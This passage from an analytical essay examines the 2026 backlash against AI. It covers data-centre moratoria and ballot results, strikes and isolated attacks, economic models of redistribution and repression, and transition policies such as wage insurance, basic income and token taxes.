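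Campaigners also asked for general bans. State legislators filed more than 300 bills about data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and in 14 states they proposed a moratorium (a temporary stop) on new construction. These proposals came from both parties. Maine fell one House vote short of becoming the first state to ban data centres, according to Data Center Watch. By September New York had a statewide moratorium on the largest new data centres, and Cleveland's city council had approved its own pause. Data Center Watch (2026) notes in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that some governments were now imposing restrictions before any developer had proposed a project.

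The campaigns against data centres meet several conditions that help turn grievances into action. Residents already think of themselves as a group, know which company wants to build and which officials will decide, and have good reason to think they can win. Translators who lose work to software have no council meeting where they can object. *AI Zillionaires Are Starting to Get Scared* (Wilkins, 2026) describes data centres as one of the few tangible points of leverage that ordinary people have against the industry.

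Those victories may also help to keep the campaigns peaceful. When officials refuse a project, they remove the grievance and show other towns that voting and complaining can work. The English labourers of 1830 had no comparable success to copy.

### The elections of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that only one town voted in favour of data centres. *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026) describes voters approving bans and moratoria. The results show that opponents usually win once the question reaches the ballot, but not that 98% of American towns would refuse a data centre, because votes were held only where somebody had cared enough to call one.

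Data centres were also an issue in Texas elections. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that James Talarico, who won a US Senate seat, wanted to end the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres, which could cost a projected $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet. Texas also elected its first Democratic agriculture commissioner in 40 years, who supports communities fighting data centres.

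But winning candidates had many other policies, so nobody can tell from the results how many votes this one moved. Planetizen, the planning news site McLaren writes for, reported that Texas, Ohio and Georgia changed party control but data centres had a mixed effect on the vote in rural counties. It also reported that some leading Democrats in the House of Representatives wanted a national moratorium.

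### What opponents object to

Wilkins quotes the investor Mark Cuban as saying that data centres have become "a proxy for the hate towards AI" and for the concentration of wealth it is creating. If he is right, the campaigns against them are evidence that relative deprivation is already driving a backlash against AI.

People who oppose data centers mostly give more practical reasons. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports anger over utility bills and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting the same battle for years.

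| Grievance | What kind of grievance it is |
|---|---|
| Higher electricity bills | A real loss |
| Pollution and pressure on water supplies | A real loss, in health or comfort as well as money |
| Fewer jobs | A real loss for people who lose work or pay, an expectation gap for graduates who can't start the career they trained for, and a worry for many others |
| Tax breaks for technology companies while public services shrink | Relative deprivation, on top of a real loss for those who relied on the services |
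| The wealth of AI companies' owners | Relative deprivation, if people feel that they have been unfairly left behind |
| Secretive decisions and distrust of the companies | An objection to who decides and how, which people can have even if they lose nothing |
| Fear that AI will cause a catastrophe | A fear for everyone, including the owners |

Asking what would settle a complaint can help show whether it is about a direct cost or relative deprivation. Suppose a data centre adds $20 a month to a family's electricity bill. If the family would stop objecting once the company paid the $20, their complaint is about a direct cost. If they would still object because the owners were getting rich with the help of a tax break, it is about relative deprivation. Many people probably have both complaints.

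Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, Texas, gave the clearest statement of relative deprivation when he told Ruddock that rural voters understood that "the same people who are closing our schools" were giving billions to data centres. He compared rural people with a favoured industry, treated the difference as unfair and blamed particular officials. But he was speaking as an organiser, and the voters he described may have cared more about their bills.

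Some evidence supports Cuban's view. Towns that restrict data centres before anyone has applied to build one there can't be reacting to harm they have already suffered. People also have reason to choose practical arguments, because a council can refuse a building over its water use but not easily over its owners' wealth. But residents have long fought landfills and wind farms, which have nothing to do with AI. The state and national organisations that have joined the campaigns also concentrate on energy, water, land and electricity bills, according to Data Center Watch. Relative deprivation probably adds to the opposition in many places, but the direct harms could explain most of it.

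### Strikes and attacks

Strikes over AI have mostly been disputes with employers. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike for months in 2023, partly to prevent losses by limiting how studios could use AI. Video-game performers sought similar protections in a strike that began in July 2024 and lasted almost eleven months.

In September 2025 the South Korean company SK Hynix, which makes memory chips for AI systems, agreed to share a tenth of its operating profit with its staff. Unions at Samsung Electronics, a rival chipmaker, then demanded a larger share of Samsung's profits and threatened to strike in 2026. Samsung's employees were not getting poorer, but they could see people doing the same kind of work at SK Hynix gaining far more from the same boom. This is much closer to pure relative deprivation than anything in the fight over data centres. However, it was a dispute about pay,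 and a strike counts as unrest only if it is political.

There has also been some violence. In April 2026 somebody fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that said "No data centers". Days later a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Prosecutors said the man they charged had written about the danger AI poses to humanity. Nobody was hurt in either attack.

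These were serious crimes, but unrest means collective action, and no crowd or organisation took part in them. The suspect in the attack on Altman's house also seems to have feared a catastrophe, which is unrelated to missing out on AI's gains. Even a prosperous and perfectly equal society could contain people who feared AI, and a few of them might be violent.

### The protests of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, several countries faced unrest, or the threat of it, on a scale far beyond anything AI has caused. *The contested social contract*, a commentary published by AIthropology Lab on 23 October 2026, describes three cases.

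| Country | What happened | What it was about |
|---|---|---|
| France | More than half a million people demonstrated on 17 October | Schools and public services |
| India | A youth-led movement protested in New Delhi, and a court extended the detention of two of its leaders | A revision of the electoral rolls that removed some 130 million names |
| Spain | Nine trade unions and tenants' organisations called a general strike for 11 November | Housing and wages |

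The French movement began in secondary schools in working-class parts of northern Paris. In India, people disagree about what the 130 million figure means, since an electoral roll can contain names that should be removed. AIthropology Lab says none of these conflicts is about AI.

Opposition to AI exists outside the United States, but it is hard to see it as the worldwide "grassroots rebellion" over jobs, water and data centres that *AI Provokes Popular Rebellion*, an opinion column (Bello, 2026), describes. During a drought in 2023, for example, Google agreed in negotiations with Uruguay to shrink a planned data centre near Montevideo and cool it with air, according to AIthropology Lab. The American campaigns, which are the best documented, have worked mainly through councils, public opinion and elections, which makes them an ordinary democratic backlash.

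Counting only protests about AI could miss some of its effects. A young person who can't find a first job may march about unemployment, and a family whose electricity bill has gone up may march about the cost of living, without mentioning AI. Many of the people who lost work to robots seem to have voted over immigration and trade. The Swing riots also had several causes besides the machines that labourers broke. Nothing yet suggests that AI contributed to the protests in France, India or Spain, but if it does help to cause a large protest, the protesters may well be marching about something else.

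## Would much faster AI growth calm politics or inflame it?

The backlash of 2026 arose during an AI boom that had hardly raised most people's pay. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI might let an economy grow much faster, by 10–20% a year for a sustained period. An economy growing at 10% a year doubles in a little over seven years, compared with 35 years at 2%, a more ordinary rate for a rich country. No rich country has sustained growth of 10% or more, so any forecast of the political effects relies on argument and partial precedents.

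### Plenty for everyone

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, hopes that abundance will bring peace. According to a TIME profile, he expects AI to make energy free and conflicts over scarce resources to fade. The investor Vinod Khosla makes a similar argument about domestic politics on the Khosla Ventures website. He expects AI to create more than enough wealth to go round, and points out that voters control the tax system and can use it to manage the transition. Neither man promises immediate calm, and Fortune (2026) reports that Hassabis expects a turbulent transition first.

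The best argument that faster growth would calm politics predates the AI boom. In *Capitalism, economic growth & democracy*, the economist Benjamin Friedman (2007) says that people compare their incomes with what they used to have and with what the people around them have. He thinks that satisfaction with the first comparison can partly make up for dissatisfaction with the second. A family that lives better each year, and trusts that this will continue, cares less about staying ahead of its neighbours. It is then more willing to accept immigrants, help the poor and share political power.

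Friedman finds this pattern in American attitudes to immigrants. Mobs attacked immigrants in the 1850s, but the violence largely stopped during the industrial boom after the Civil War. Hostility returned with the farm depression of the 1880s and 1890s. Congress passed harsh immigration laws in 1921 and 1924, after two downturns, and replaced them only in 1965, during a long expansion. In Germany, the Nazi Party won 2.8% of the vote in 1928, before the Depression.

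He admits exceptions, above all the 1930s, when the Depression made American society more open. He suspects this happened because people felt they were all in trouble together. His examples also concern tolerance and democratic reform, not calm. During the 1960s expansion, immigration reform and the Watts riot came in the same year.

An AI boom might not meet Friedman's conditions either, since he is writing about growth that reaches most of the population and that people trust to last. Cheap goods are of little use to a family that has lost its income. Khosla's forecast also depends on what he calls the right policies, so it describes what a democracy could do more than what AI will do by itself.

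### Fast gains for a few

The Bloomberg columnist Adrian Wooldridge (2026), in *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever*, expects rebellions on an unprecedented scale unless governments handle the change well. He argues that economic revolutions cause grievances because they upset established ways of doing things, make a few people extremely rich and leave ordinary people feeling powerless. He thinks AI will do this faster than any earlier technology. Many ordinary Americans got electricity only about four decades after Edison first demonstrated electric light in public, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within months. Fortunes could reach trillions of dollars instead of billions. Wooldridge also thinks technology bosses invite blame by predicting terrible consequences and then carrying on.

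His point about powerlessness is the hardest for believers in abundance to answer. If software rejects a woman's job application and nobody will explain why, neither cheaper goods nor a monthly payment will settle her complaint, because she objects to having no say and may not have lost any money.

The comparison with electricity is much weaker because companies had to wire millions of homes before people could use electric light, while most of ChatGPT's first users already had a phone or a computer. Trying a chatbot is also very different from losing a job to one. Wooldridge cites a poll in which 40% of Americans feared losing their jobs to technology, up from 28% two years earlier, but payroll records show much less damage to jobs than those fears suggest.

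His historical examples don't show that such anger brings down governments. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed more than a thousand machines between 1811 and 1817. The government sent as many as 14,000 troops against them and won.

### Workers who want different things

In *AI taking your job isn't the only problem, it's dividing workers too*, Carlos Felipe Balcázar, a political scientist at University College London, doubts that AI will unite enough people for a revolt. In one example, an assembler on an American production line earns about 70% as much as a machine specialist. Automation threatens the assembler's job but makes the specialist more productive, so each day on strike costs the specialist more. Collective bargaining also tends to narrow the pay gap at the specialist's expense. The assembler therefore has good reason to protest, while the specialist has good reason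 to keep working. The Luddites were not divided in this way because the new machines devalued the skills of most workers in their trade at once.

In *Unions and robots*, Balcázar adds that as skilled workers lose interest in unions, the unions have less money and fewer volunteers to offer politicians, and so less influence over them.

Some evidence links automation to political disengagement. In a doctoral thesis, Agnolin found that union membership had declined more in the European regions more exposed to automation, mainly because jobs had moved out of unionised industries. In exposed parts of the United States, fewer people from the affected occupations ran for office. *Engaged Robots, and Disengaged Workers* (González-Rostani, 2022) links exposure to technological change with political apathy, using surveys from 23 European countries. In their review, *Automation, Digitalization, and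 Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, Gallego and Kurer (2022) report that workers in routine jobs have lost most and lean towards populist parties, while a large group has gained from digital technology.

Most of this evidence is about robots and older software, and Balcázar's own theory gives a reason to expect something different from AI. Balcázar (2025), in *A theory of redistributive conflict for the age of automation*, models workers and firms who fight over how to divide what they produce. Each side can spend its time and money on production or on politics, such as union activity, lobbying and campaign donations. In the simplest version,

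**workers' share = workers' political effort ÷ (workers' effort + firms' effort)**

Suppose workers and firms divide output in proportion to the political effort each puts in. If workers put in 10 units and firms put in 30, workers get a quarter of the output. A technology that makes an hour of work more valuable gives workers a reason to spend less time on politics, such as union meetings. But if AI takes over skilled tasks, such as writing or coding, an hour of work is worth less, and workers give up less by spending it on politics. If they doubled their effort to 20 and firms stayed at 30, their share would rise to 40%, though of a smaller output. Firms would probably respond by putting in more effort too. Balcázar concludes that where a technology devalues skills, as he thinks AI does, the conflict becomes more intense even though workers become weaker.

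So his article predicts division, but his model predicts a fight. *AI and cosmopolitanism*, a set of work-in-progress slides by Balcázar, Becher and Stegmuller (2024), also considers whether AI might increase collective action because it doesn't divide workers so clearly into winners and losers. In a representative survey of American workers, Golin and Rauh (*The Impact of Fear of Automation*) found that those who feared losing their jobs to robots or AI were more inclined to join a union and favoured higher taxes. Wooldridge adds that Bernie Sanders on the left and Josh Hawley on the right now often sound interchangeable about AI.

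Balcázar also argues that the halting problem will prevent AI from ever replacing most jobs. Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. But accounting doesn't require solving the halting problem, so Turing's proof is irrelevant to whether software can do an accountant's work.

Workers too divided to make a revolution could still fight each other. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, facing a bloc of people it has pushed aside. Jedlička also notes that many of the threatened workers are now skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than weavers did.

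### Rulers who no longer need workers

Balcázar's firms still need workers. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) considers what would happen if firms didn't. He accepts Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that elites made concessions to prevent unrest, and adds that strikes and riots threatened production as well as the elites' safety. If AI and robots did nearly all the work, a general strike would stop very little production.

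Armies have given people similar leverage. A country's military strength has always depended on the size, health and skills of its population, which gave rulers a reason to pay for schools and hospitals. Rulers also had to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. Amodei fears that a handful of people could one day operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He thinks a population without powerful AI of its own would find it very hard to overthrow a government that had it.

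Carvalho expects taxation to become harder too. A rich family that owns a car factory now pays tax on its profits, its workers' wages and whatever it buys. If the family converted the factory to make robots that cooked, cleaned and grew its food, it would have few transactions left for a government to tax. Meanwhile, governments could use AI to watch for dissent. Carvalho cites research finding that Chinese local governments bought facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that these purchases helped suppress further unrest.

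He presents all this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. Other writers think people could lose influence without any plan or coup. Jedlička summarises a 2025 argument by Kulveit and colleagues about gradual disempowerment, in which AI takes over more and more work, culture and administration until institutions no longer serve human interests.

Jedlička objects that these scenarios treat the public as onlookers. He thinks people would fight back, as they often have during disruptive technological change, and that they could do so before AI can do what they fear. He calls an upheaval caused by expectation alone a "social singularity". The American towns that restricted data centres before anyone had proposed one are a very mild example of people acting early.

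Workers also have leverage at the moment. Samsung's employees could threaten to strike for a share of the AI boom because the boom needs their chips. Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC) describes workers' leverage over AI as significant right now. An article in New Labor Forum describes a trend towards weaker leverage, as large employers including Walmart and Starbucks use AI to monitor staff messages, which could help them spot organisers.

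Retired people are the best counterexample to the claim that only economically useful people have power. They can't strike and their labour isn't worth much, but governments are reluctant to cut their pensions because they vote. Losing economic leverage would therefore matter much less where elections still decided who ruled. The oil monarchies are a less comforting precedent, since the Saudi government responded to the calls for protest in 2011 by giving people money but not the vote.

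If Carvalho is right, people could stop protesting because they no longer believe protest can work. There could then be as little unrest as in Hassabis's age of abundance, so a lack of riots would not show that people were content.

### Redistribution or repression

Owners who still feared a revolt would have to decide whether to share their gains or suppress the opposition. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, model this choice. If workers revolt successfully, the owners lose their capital for ever. The larger capital's share of income, the more workers stand to gain from revolting, and the smaller their wages, the less they have to lose. In the simplest version,

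**chance that the regime survives = (1 ÷ β) × (labour share ÷ capital share)**

where β measures how strong the threat of revolt is. Each firm ignores its own small effect on that threat, so firms together automate more than is good for them as a class. A government that served only the owners could limit automation, tax the owners to pay for public services, or repress the workers.

Suppose β is 2, and repression costs 10% of output and cuts the chance of a successful revolt to 10%.

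| Labour share | Chance of successful revolt if the government does nothing | Owners' expected share of output if it does nothing | Owners' expected share if it represses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 30% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 36% |
| 40% | 67% | 20% | 45% |

The owners do better without repression when the labour share is 60%, but much better with it once the share falls to 50%. The table leaves out redistribution, which can be better for the owners than doing nothing. But redistribution has to grow as automation spreads, while repression costs the same share of output. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that as capital accumulates, the owners' government eventually chooses repression unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive.

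They extend the result to democracies, where workers are the majority and tax the owners as much as they can. With the same 10% figures, owners in a nearly fully automated economy would support a coup if the government could tax away more than 19% of their income. Many rich democracies already tax capital income more heavily without facing a coup. Those economies are far from fully automated, but the low threshold also reflects the model's assumptions that all owners act together and that overthrowing a democracy costs them no more than running a repressive state.

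The model is not based on data, and governments have not always chosen repression. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the Mexican state repressed miners who feared losing their jobs, while American authorities found new ways to compensate miners during the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943.

The model also differs from Carvalho's account on whether workers could still revolt. In the model, automation gives workers a stronger motive to revolt and leaves them just as able to do it, so unrest should rise. Carvalho thinks automation would take that ability away, so unrest should fade. In both cases, workers cannot rely on the owners' fear to bring them a fair share.

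### Five years of fast growth

Friedman's optimism and Wooldridge's pessimism both depend on who gains and what people expect. Suppose someone and the people she compares herself with all start with an income of 100.

| What happens | Her income after five years | The income she expected | Expectation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's income grows 10% a year, as everyone expects | 161 | 161 | none |
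| Her income grows 3% a year and her reference group's grows 15%, so she expects 9% | 116 | 154 | 25% |
| Leaders promise 10% a year and she gets 3% | 116 | 161 | 28% |

The last two rows are the clearest example of the Tocqueville paradox, because she is 16% richer than when she started and has suffered no loss.

The second row assumes that she expects growth halfway between her own and her reference group's, a weighting chosen only for illustration. If the group's growth counted for a quarter instead of a half, she would expect 6% a year and the gap would be 13%. At three quarters, the gap would be 34%. If she thought their gains had no bearing on her own prospects, there would be no expectation gap, although she might still resent that they now earned 201.

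The third row needs her to believe the promise, which most Americans, with their low hopes for AI, might not do.

Even the woman in the first row may not stay calm. If growth slowed from 10% to 3% after the fifth year and she kept expecting 10%, three years later she would have 176 and expect 214, a gap of 18%. Friedman's families are relaxed about their neighbours because they trust that their own incomes will keep rising. A society used to 10% growth could find 3% hard to accept, although 3% is healthy by today's standards.

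An investment bust would be worse, because it would combine every kind of grievance. Companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and if profits disappointed, share prices would fall and construction would stop. Construction workers and many others would lose their jobs, people close to retirement would lose savings, and people who had been told to expect abundance would feel cheated. Wooldridge notes that in the railway booms of the nineteenth century, ordinary investors generally bore the losses while magnates such as Leland Stanford ended up richer than ever. The AI software would still work after the crash, so companies short of money might use it to replace more staff. Of these cases, this one is the closest to Davies's J-curve. It is also the only one in which incomes fall, which is the change that most clearly precedes unrest in the cross-country evidence.

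### What speed changes

Fast growth can open a gap between what people expect and what they get before anyone has time to respond. If people expect 5% growth a year and get 3%, the gap takes about 17 years to reach the 28% in the third row of the table. If they expect 10% and still get 3%, it takes five years. A government would face several elections in the first case and only one or two in the second.

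Workers would also have less time to adjust. When machines took over farm work, people moved into factories and offices over generations. Amodei thinks AI will be harder to adapt to because it is improving so quickly and can do so many kinds of work. A law graduate who can't find a job might once have tried finance or consulting, but AI could disrupt all three at once. In 2025 he predicted that it could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Someone who started a three-year degree to escape could graduate to find AI already doing the work they had trained for.

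Tax systems could come under strain just as quickly. Carvalho points out that if people lose their jobs, governments lose income-tax revenue while more people need support. But faster growth would create more to share. Khosla imagines American growth rising from 2% to 5% a year. After ten years, an economy that began at 100 would reach 163 instead of 122, and the extra 41 could pay for a great deal if the government managed to tax it.

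Faster growth might also lead people to adjust their expectations sooner, which would help. Hopes can fall quickly, as they did among Black Americans in the North in the mid-1960s. Adam Smith, whom Friedman quotes, thought that people sooner or later get used to any permanent situation, meaning one that nobody expects to change. But people in an economy that doubled every seven years would have no settled standard to get used to.

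If AI eventually weakens workers, faster AI growth would also shorten the period in which they can bargain. The risk of unrest might then be highest in the years when many people have already lost out but employers and armies still need them. Nobody can say when that period would begin or how long it would last.

### Goods that stay scarce

AI could make software, medical advice and perhaps manufactured goods very cheap, but it can't make more land in the centre of a city. Economists call such land a positional good, meaning a good that only a few people can have or whose value depends on having more or better than other people. When incomes rise unevenly, the people whose incomes rise most can outbid everyone else for these goods.

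Suppose a nurse earns 100 and pays 30 in rent. Over five years her income grows to 116, while local people with shares in AI companies double their incomes and bid up the price of homes. If her rent rises to 45, she has 71 left for everything else, up from 70. If it rises to 48, she has 68 left, and other people's gains have caused her a loss even though her pay went up. Cheaper goods could make up for it, because her 68 might buy more than 70 used to. Robots might also build flats more cheaply, if planners and neighbours allow it.

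Status is scarce in a stricter sense, since only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth. Friedman's argument implies that people mind their rank less while their lives are improving. Such improvement may not comfort a translator who has lost her profession and not just her income rank, even if the government replaces all her pay.

Political influence may be the most important of these goods. In Balcázar's formula, each side's influence depends on its effort relative to the other's. Suppose workers and firms each spend a fixed share of their income on politics, initially 10 and 30 units. If income growth raises workers' spending to 11.6 and firms' to 60, the workers' share of influence falls from 25% to 16%, even though they are richer. Carvalho expects the owners of AI to use their wealth for lobbying, political donations and the media. He also sees a more direct danger, that companies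 could punish opponents by denying them access to AI they need for work.

The internet may make unequal gains from AI easier to see. AI has made its founders famous, and people who have never met a shareholder can watch one show off a new house online. But a former classmate's post about a huge bonus may hurt more than a billionaire's yacht, because the classmate is a closer comparison. The same post could also encourage someone who thinks her turn is coming, as in Hirschman's tunnel analogy.

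### Countries without AI companies

If two countries started with equal incomes and one grew by 15% a year while the other grew by 3%, the first would be 73% richer after five years. Amodei worries that Silicon Valley's economy could run at a different speed from the rest of the world's. Carvalho expects the United States and China to dominate, and thinks most developing countries would have little to bargain with except scarce minerals. He also explains that other governments would struggle to tax the profits, because an AI company could put its patents and software in a tax haven and charge its local branches so much to use them that the branches reported hardly any profit.

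A gap between countries may anger people less than a gap between neighbours, but it can still matter politically. Friedman writes that by 1990 the average living standard in the Soviet Union was a third of that in the United States, and Poland's was an eighth of West Germany's. He thinks communism fell partly because enough people, including most of the ruling elite, understood that they were falling further behind. Soviet citizens could blame their own system, but people in a country with no AI industry could blame foreign companies, which on Hirschman's account would make them lose patience sooner. They might demand tariffs or bans, or emigrate, before they rioted.

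The gap would be narrower if cheap AI were nearly as good as the most expensive AI. Carvalho thought this became more likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download. Every country could then run its own systems, and the leading companies would lose much of their power over prices. Large profits might still go to whoever built the most popular products on the models, as they did with the internet.

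Governments would also handle the shock differently. Jedlička thinks the European Union's tradition of protecting workers may help it absorb job losses, and that the Chinese Communist Party can control both how companies use AI and what people hear about it. The United States has weaker worker protections and less state control. It has the most to gain from AI and, by his reasoning, may also have the most open conflict over it.

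## What could transition policy do about the risk?

Transition policy means measures that spread the gains or cushion the losses while AI changes the economy. A government can succeed at replacing lost wages, narrowing the gap with people who gained more, or keeping a promise, and still fail at the other two.

The first two also differ a lot in cost. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI raises the wages of workers it helps and lowers the wages of workers it can replace. Total output grows, so taxing the workers who gain and compensating those who lose can leave everyone better off than before. Suppose AI helps a designer who earns 60 and competes with a clerk who earns 40.

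| | Pay before tax (designer, clerk) | Tax on the designer that keeps the clerk at 40 | Tax that keeps the clerk at two fifths of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60, 40 | none | none |
| Early AI | 100, 30 | 10% | 22% |
| Advanced AI | 180, 20 | 11% | 33% |

Keeping the split constant requires a tax that rises as AI improves. Preventing a loss of income is much cheaper, but it leaves the clerk with 40 out of 200, half her former share. The model assumes that people work just as hard whatever the tax rate, so both taxes would cost more in practice.

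### Cushioning losses

American unemployment insurance usually pays laid-off workers about half their former wage, up to a limit, for 26 weeks. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) point out that this system has the advantages of already existing and not requiring proof that AI caused the layoff. But someone whose whole occupation is shrinking may need longer than six months to retrain and find work.

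Economists disagree about how much extending unemployment benefits discourages people from looking for jobs. Dynan and colleagues cite a study in which unemployed people searched harder when their payments were about to end. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) cites research that found extensions did little to reduce job search during the Great Recession and the pandemic.

The system also does nothing for graduates who have never had a job, and young people seeking first jobs have had the clearest setbacks so far. Anthropic proposes monthly payments to new entrants who can't find work after a documented search, but only once unemployment reaches about 10%.

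Wage insurance helps people who find new work at lower pay. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), an American programme for people who lost jobs to foreign trade, workers aged 50 and over could claim half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. A machinist whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 would have received $5,000 a year. Hyman and co-authors (cited by Dynan and colleagues) found that eligible workers were more likely to have jobs afterwards, with no notable difference in their long-run earnings. Anthropic reports American evidence that the scheme pays for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher income tax, but says studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

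Wage insurance can create its own grievance. Two people doing the same job for the same pay would take home different amounts because one of them used to earn more.

Retraining has a mixed record in the United States, which spends a smaller share of national income on it than the average rich country does, less than a fifth as much. The most successful programmes train people for particular industries that are hiring nearby. Hyman also found that TAA's training and other support raised earnings for most of a decade, though the gain faded towards the end, perhaps because technology kept changing what employers wanted.

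Local aid is meant to help places rather than individual workers. A town that loses its main employer also loses tax revenue, and may have to cut services just as more residents need them. Dynan and colleagues expect AI to cause less of this local damage than Chinese imports did, because it would hit occupations spread across the country. Local aid can also miss the workers who lost their jobs. After the import shock, employment in the worst-hit places eventually recovered, but almost all the recovery came from new people entering the local workforce, and very few of the workers who had lost jobs got new ones.

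These studies measured jobs and earnings, so they can't show whether the help reduced unrest. The best hint comes from the English riots of 1830, when threshing machines led to far fewer riots in areas near manufacturing towns, where labourers could probably find other work, than in areas farther away.

### Budget cuts and unrest

There is better evidence on what happens when governments take support away. In *Austerity and anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth (2020) studied 24 European countries between 1919 and 2008. For each country and year, they added up the riots, anti-government demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions reported in the New York Times.

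| Change in government spending | Average incidents per country per year |
|---|---|
| Increase | just under 1.4 |
| Moderate cut | no higher |
| Cut of more than 3% of national income | 2.7 |
| Cut of 5% or more | about 4 |

Recessions can cause both cuts and protests, so the researchers adjusted for economic growth, population, type of government and the previous year's unrest. After these adjustments, a spending cut equal to 2.5% of national income was associated with 0.16 more incidents of unrest per 10 million people, about a fifth above the average. They estimate that when the economy shrinks by 2% in a year, raising the cut from 1% to 5% of national income adds more unrest than deepening the recession to 10%.

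That comparison may still be misleading, because a government that expects riots may decide not to cut. Ponticelli and Voth therefore looked at cuts that seemed to follow from what nearby countries had done the year before, leaving out neighbours that had unrest. By this method, the same cut added 1.7 incidents per 10 million people, ten times the earlier estimate. The neighbours' decisions were barely a strong enough predictor of a country's own cuts for the method to work well, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

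Tax rises had little or no effect on unrest, so raising taxes looks safer than cutting other services for a government that needs money to support displaced workers. There are exceptions, such as the new water charge that preceded Ireland's biggest protests in years. The link between spending cuts and unrest appeared only in democracies.

The study is weaker evidence that new spending prevents unrest. Unrest was about as common when spending rose as when governments made moderate cuts. People seem to react more to losing a benefit than to gaining one, which is a reason not to launch a generous scheme that a government may later have to withdraw.

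AI could push governments towards spending cuts. According to IPS News, the International Monetary Fund shares Carvalho's worry that tax revenue could fall just as more people need support. Even rapid growth might not prevent this. Dynan and colleagues estimate that if AI adds half a percentage point to yearly productivity growth and the richest fifth of Americans get all the extra income, federal debt after 30 years will be lower than otherwise by 49% of national income. If AI adds a full percentage point, debt would be lower by 94% of national income if the richest fifth receive the extra income partly as wages, but by no more than 49% if it all goes to owners of capital, whom they assume pay about 15% tax on it.

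### Sharing other people's gains

Governments can raise more revenue from capital without new kinds of tax, by increasing the top rates of income and corporate tax or by taxing gains that now escape tax when the owner dies. Higher rates discourage investment, though, and companies can move their profits abroad.

In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a surcharge on the use of AI models, collected when a customer pays. AI companies usually charge per million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. The tax should suit countries without AI companies, because a government could collect it from local customers even if the seller declared its profits in a tax haven. But some of the cost would fall on those customers, including small firms and workers who benefit from AI.

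Universal basic income is the best-known way to hand out the money. According to Dynan and colleagues, paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, almost as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei has suggested a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, funded by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax.

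A payment that prevents hardship can still fall behind average incomes. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a basic income fixed in money terms would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy. If average income were $60,000 and grew 10% a year, a $15,000 payment would shrink from 25% of the average to less than 10% in ten years. American retirees already face a milder version of this problem because their benefits rise with prices, while wages normally rise faster.

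A negative income tax costs less because richer people don't receive it. Someone with no earnings might get $15,000 and lose 50 cents of it for each dollar earned, so a person earning $10,000 would receive $10,000 and a person earning $30,000 would receive nothing.

Governments could also own part of the companies. Dynan and colleagues give three reasons to prefer ownership to taxes. Ownership is harder for the next government to reverse, companies have little reason to hide profits from their own shareholders, and people may see a dividend as something they have earned. The last reason matters most for relative deprivation, but it is a conjecture.

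The payments would be small at first. Based on figures in Lichtenberg's article, American households directly hold about $57 trillion of shares. A public fund that owned a tenth of them and paid out 3% of its value each year would give each resident about $500. The fund would need $5.7 trillion to buy the shares, or a law requiring companies to hand them over.

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks such schemes by how much control they give citizens. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do practically any work people can. People who receive a basic income depend on the state to keep paying it. A state that owns a fund can vote as a shareholder. If citizens own the shares themselves, they can vote too, and a government would have to confiscate their property to cut them off. Trammell and Ho also consider switches that would let citizens turn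 off machines they own, as workers now withhold their labour by striking. They admit that this would be very risky if done badly, and that it may be unnecessary, since pensioners keep their benefits without any such power.

Competition policy acts earlier, by limiting how much owners gain. Suppose a company charges 100 for an AI service that costs 40 to provide. If regulators let in a rival and the price falls to 60, the owners' profit drops from 60 to 20 and customers keep the other 40. This costs the government little, but it also makes it cheaper for an employer to replace the clerk.

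No study has tested whether any of these schemes would reduce unrest over AI. The experiment in which workers watched AI do their main task suggests only that they might be more satisfied with a tax aimed at AI than with general taxes that raise the same amount.

### Promises that people can check

A government can close an expectation gap by delivering more or promising less. If it promises 5% annual income growth for five years and people get 3%, their incomes end up 9% below what they were told to expect. If it had promised 2%, the same incomes would be 5% above expectations.

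If a government promises little, people may get less, since the model of broken promises suggests that bold promises can force elites to give up more. A government can limit that danger by making specific commitments, such as "Every laid-off worker will receive the first payment within three weeks, from next January." That promise is modest, but anyone can check whether it has been kept, unlike "AI will make everyone rich," which has no date and nobody responsible for it.

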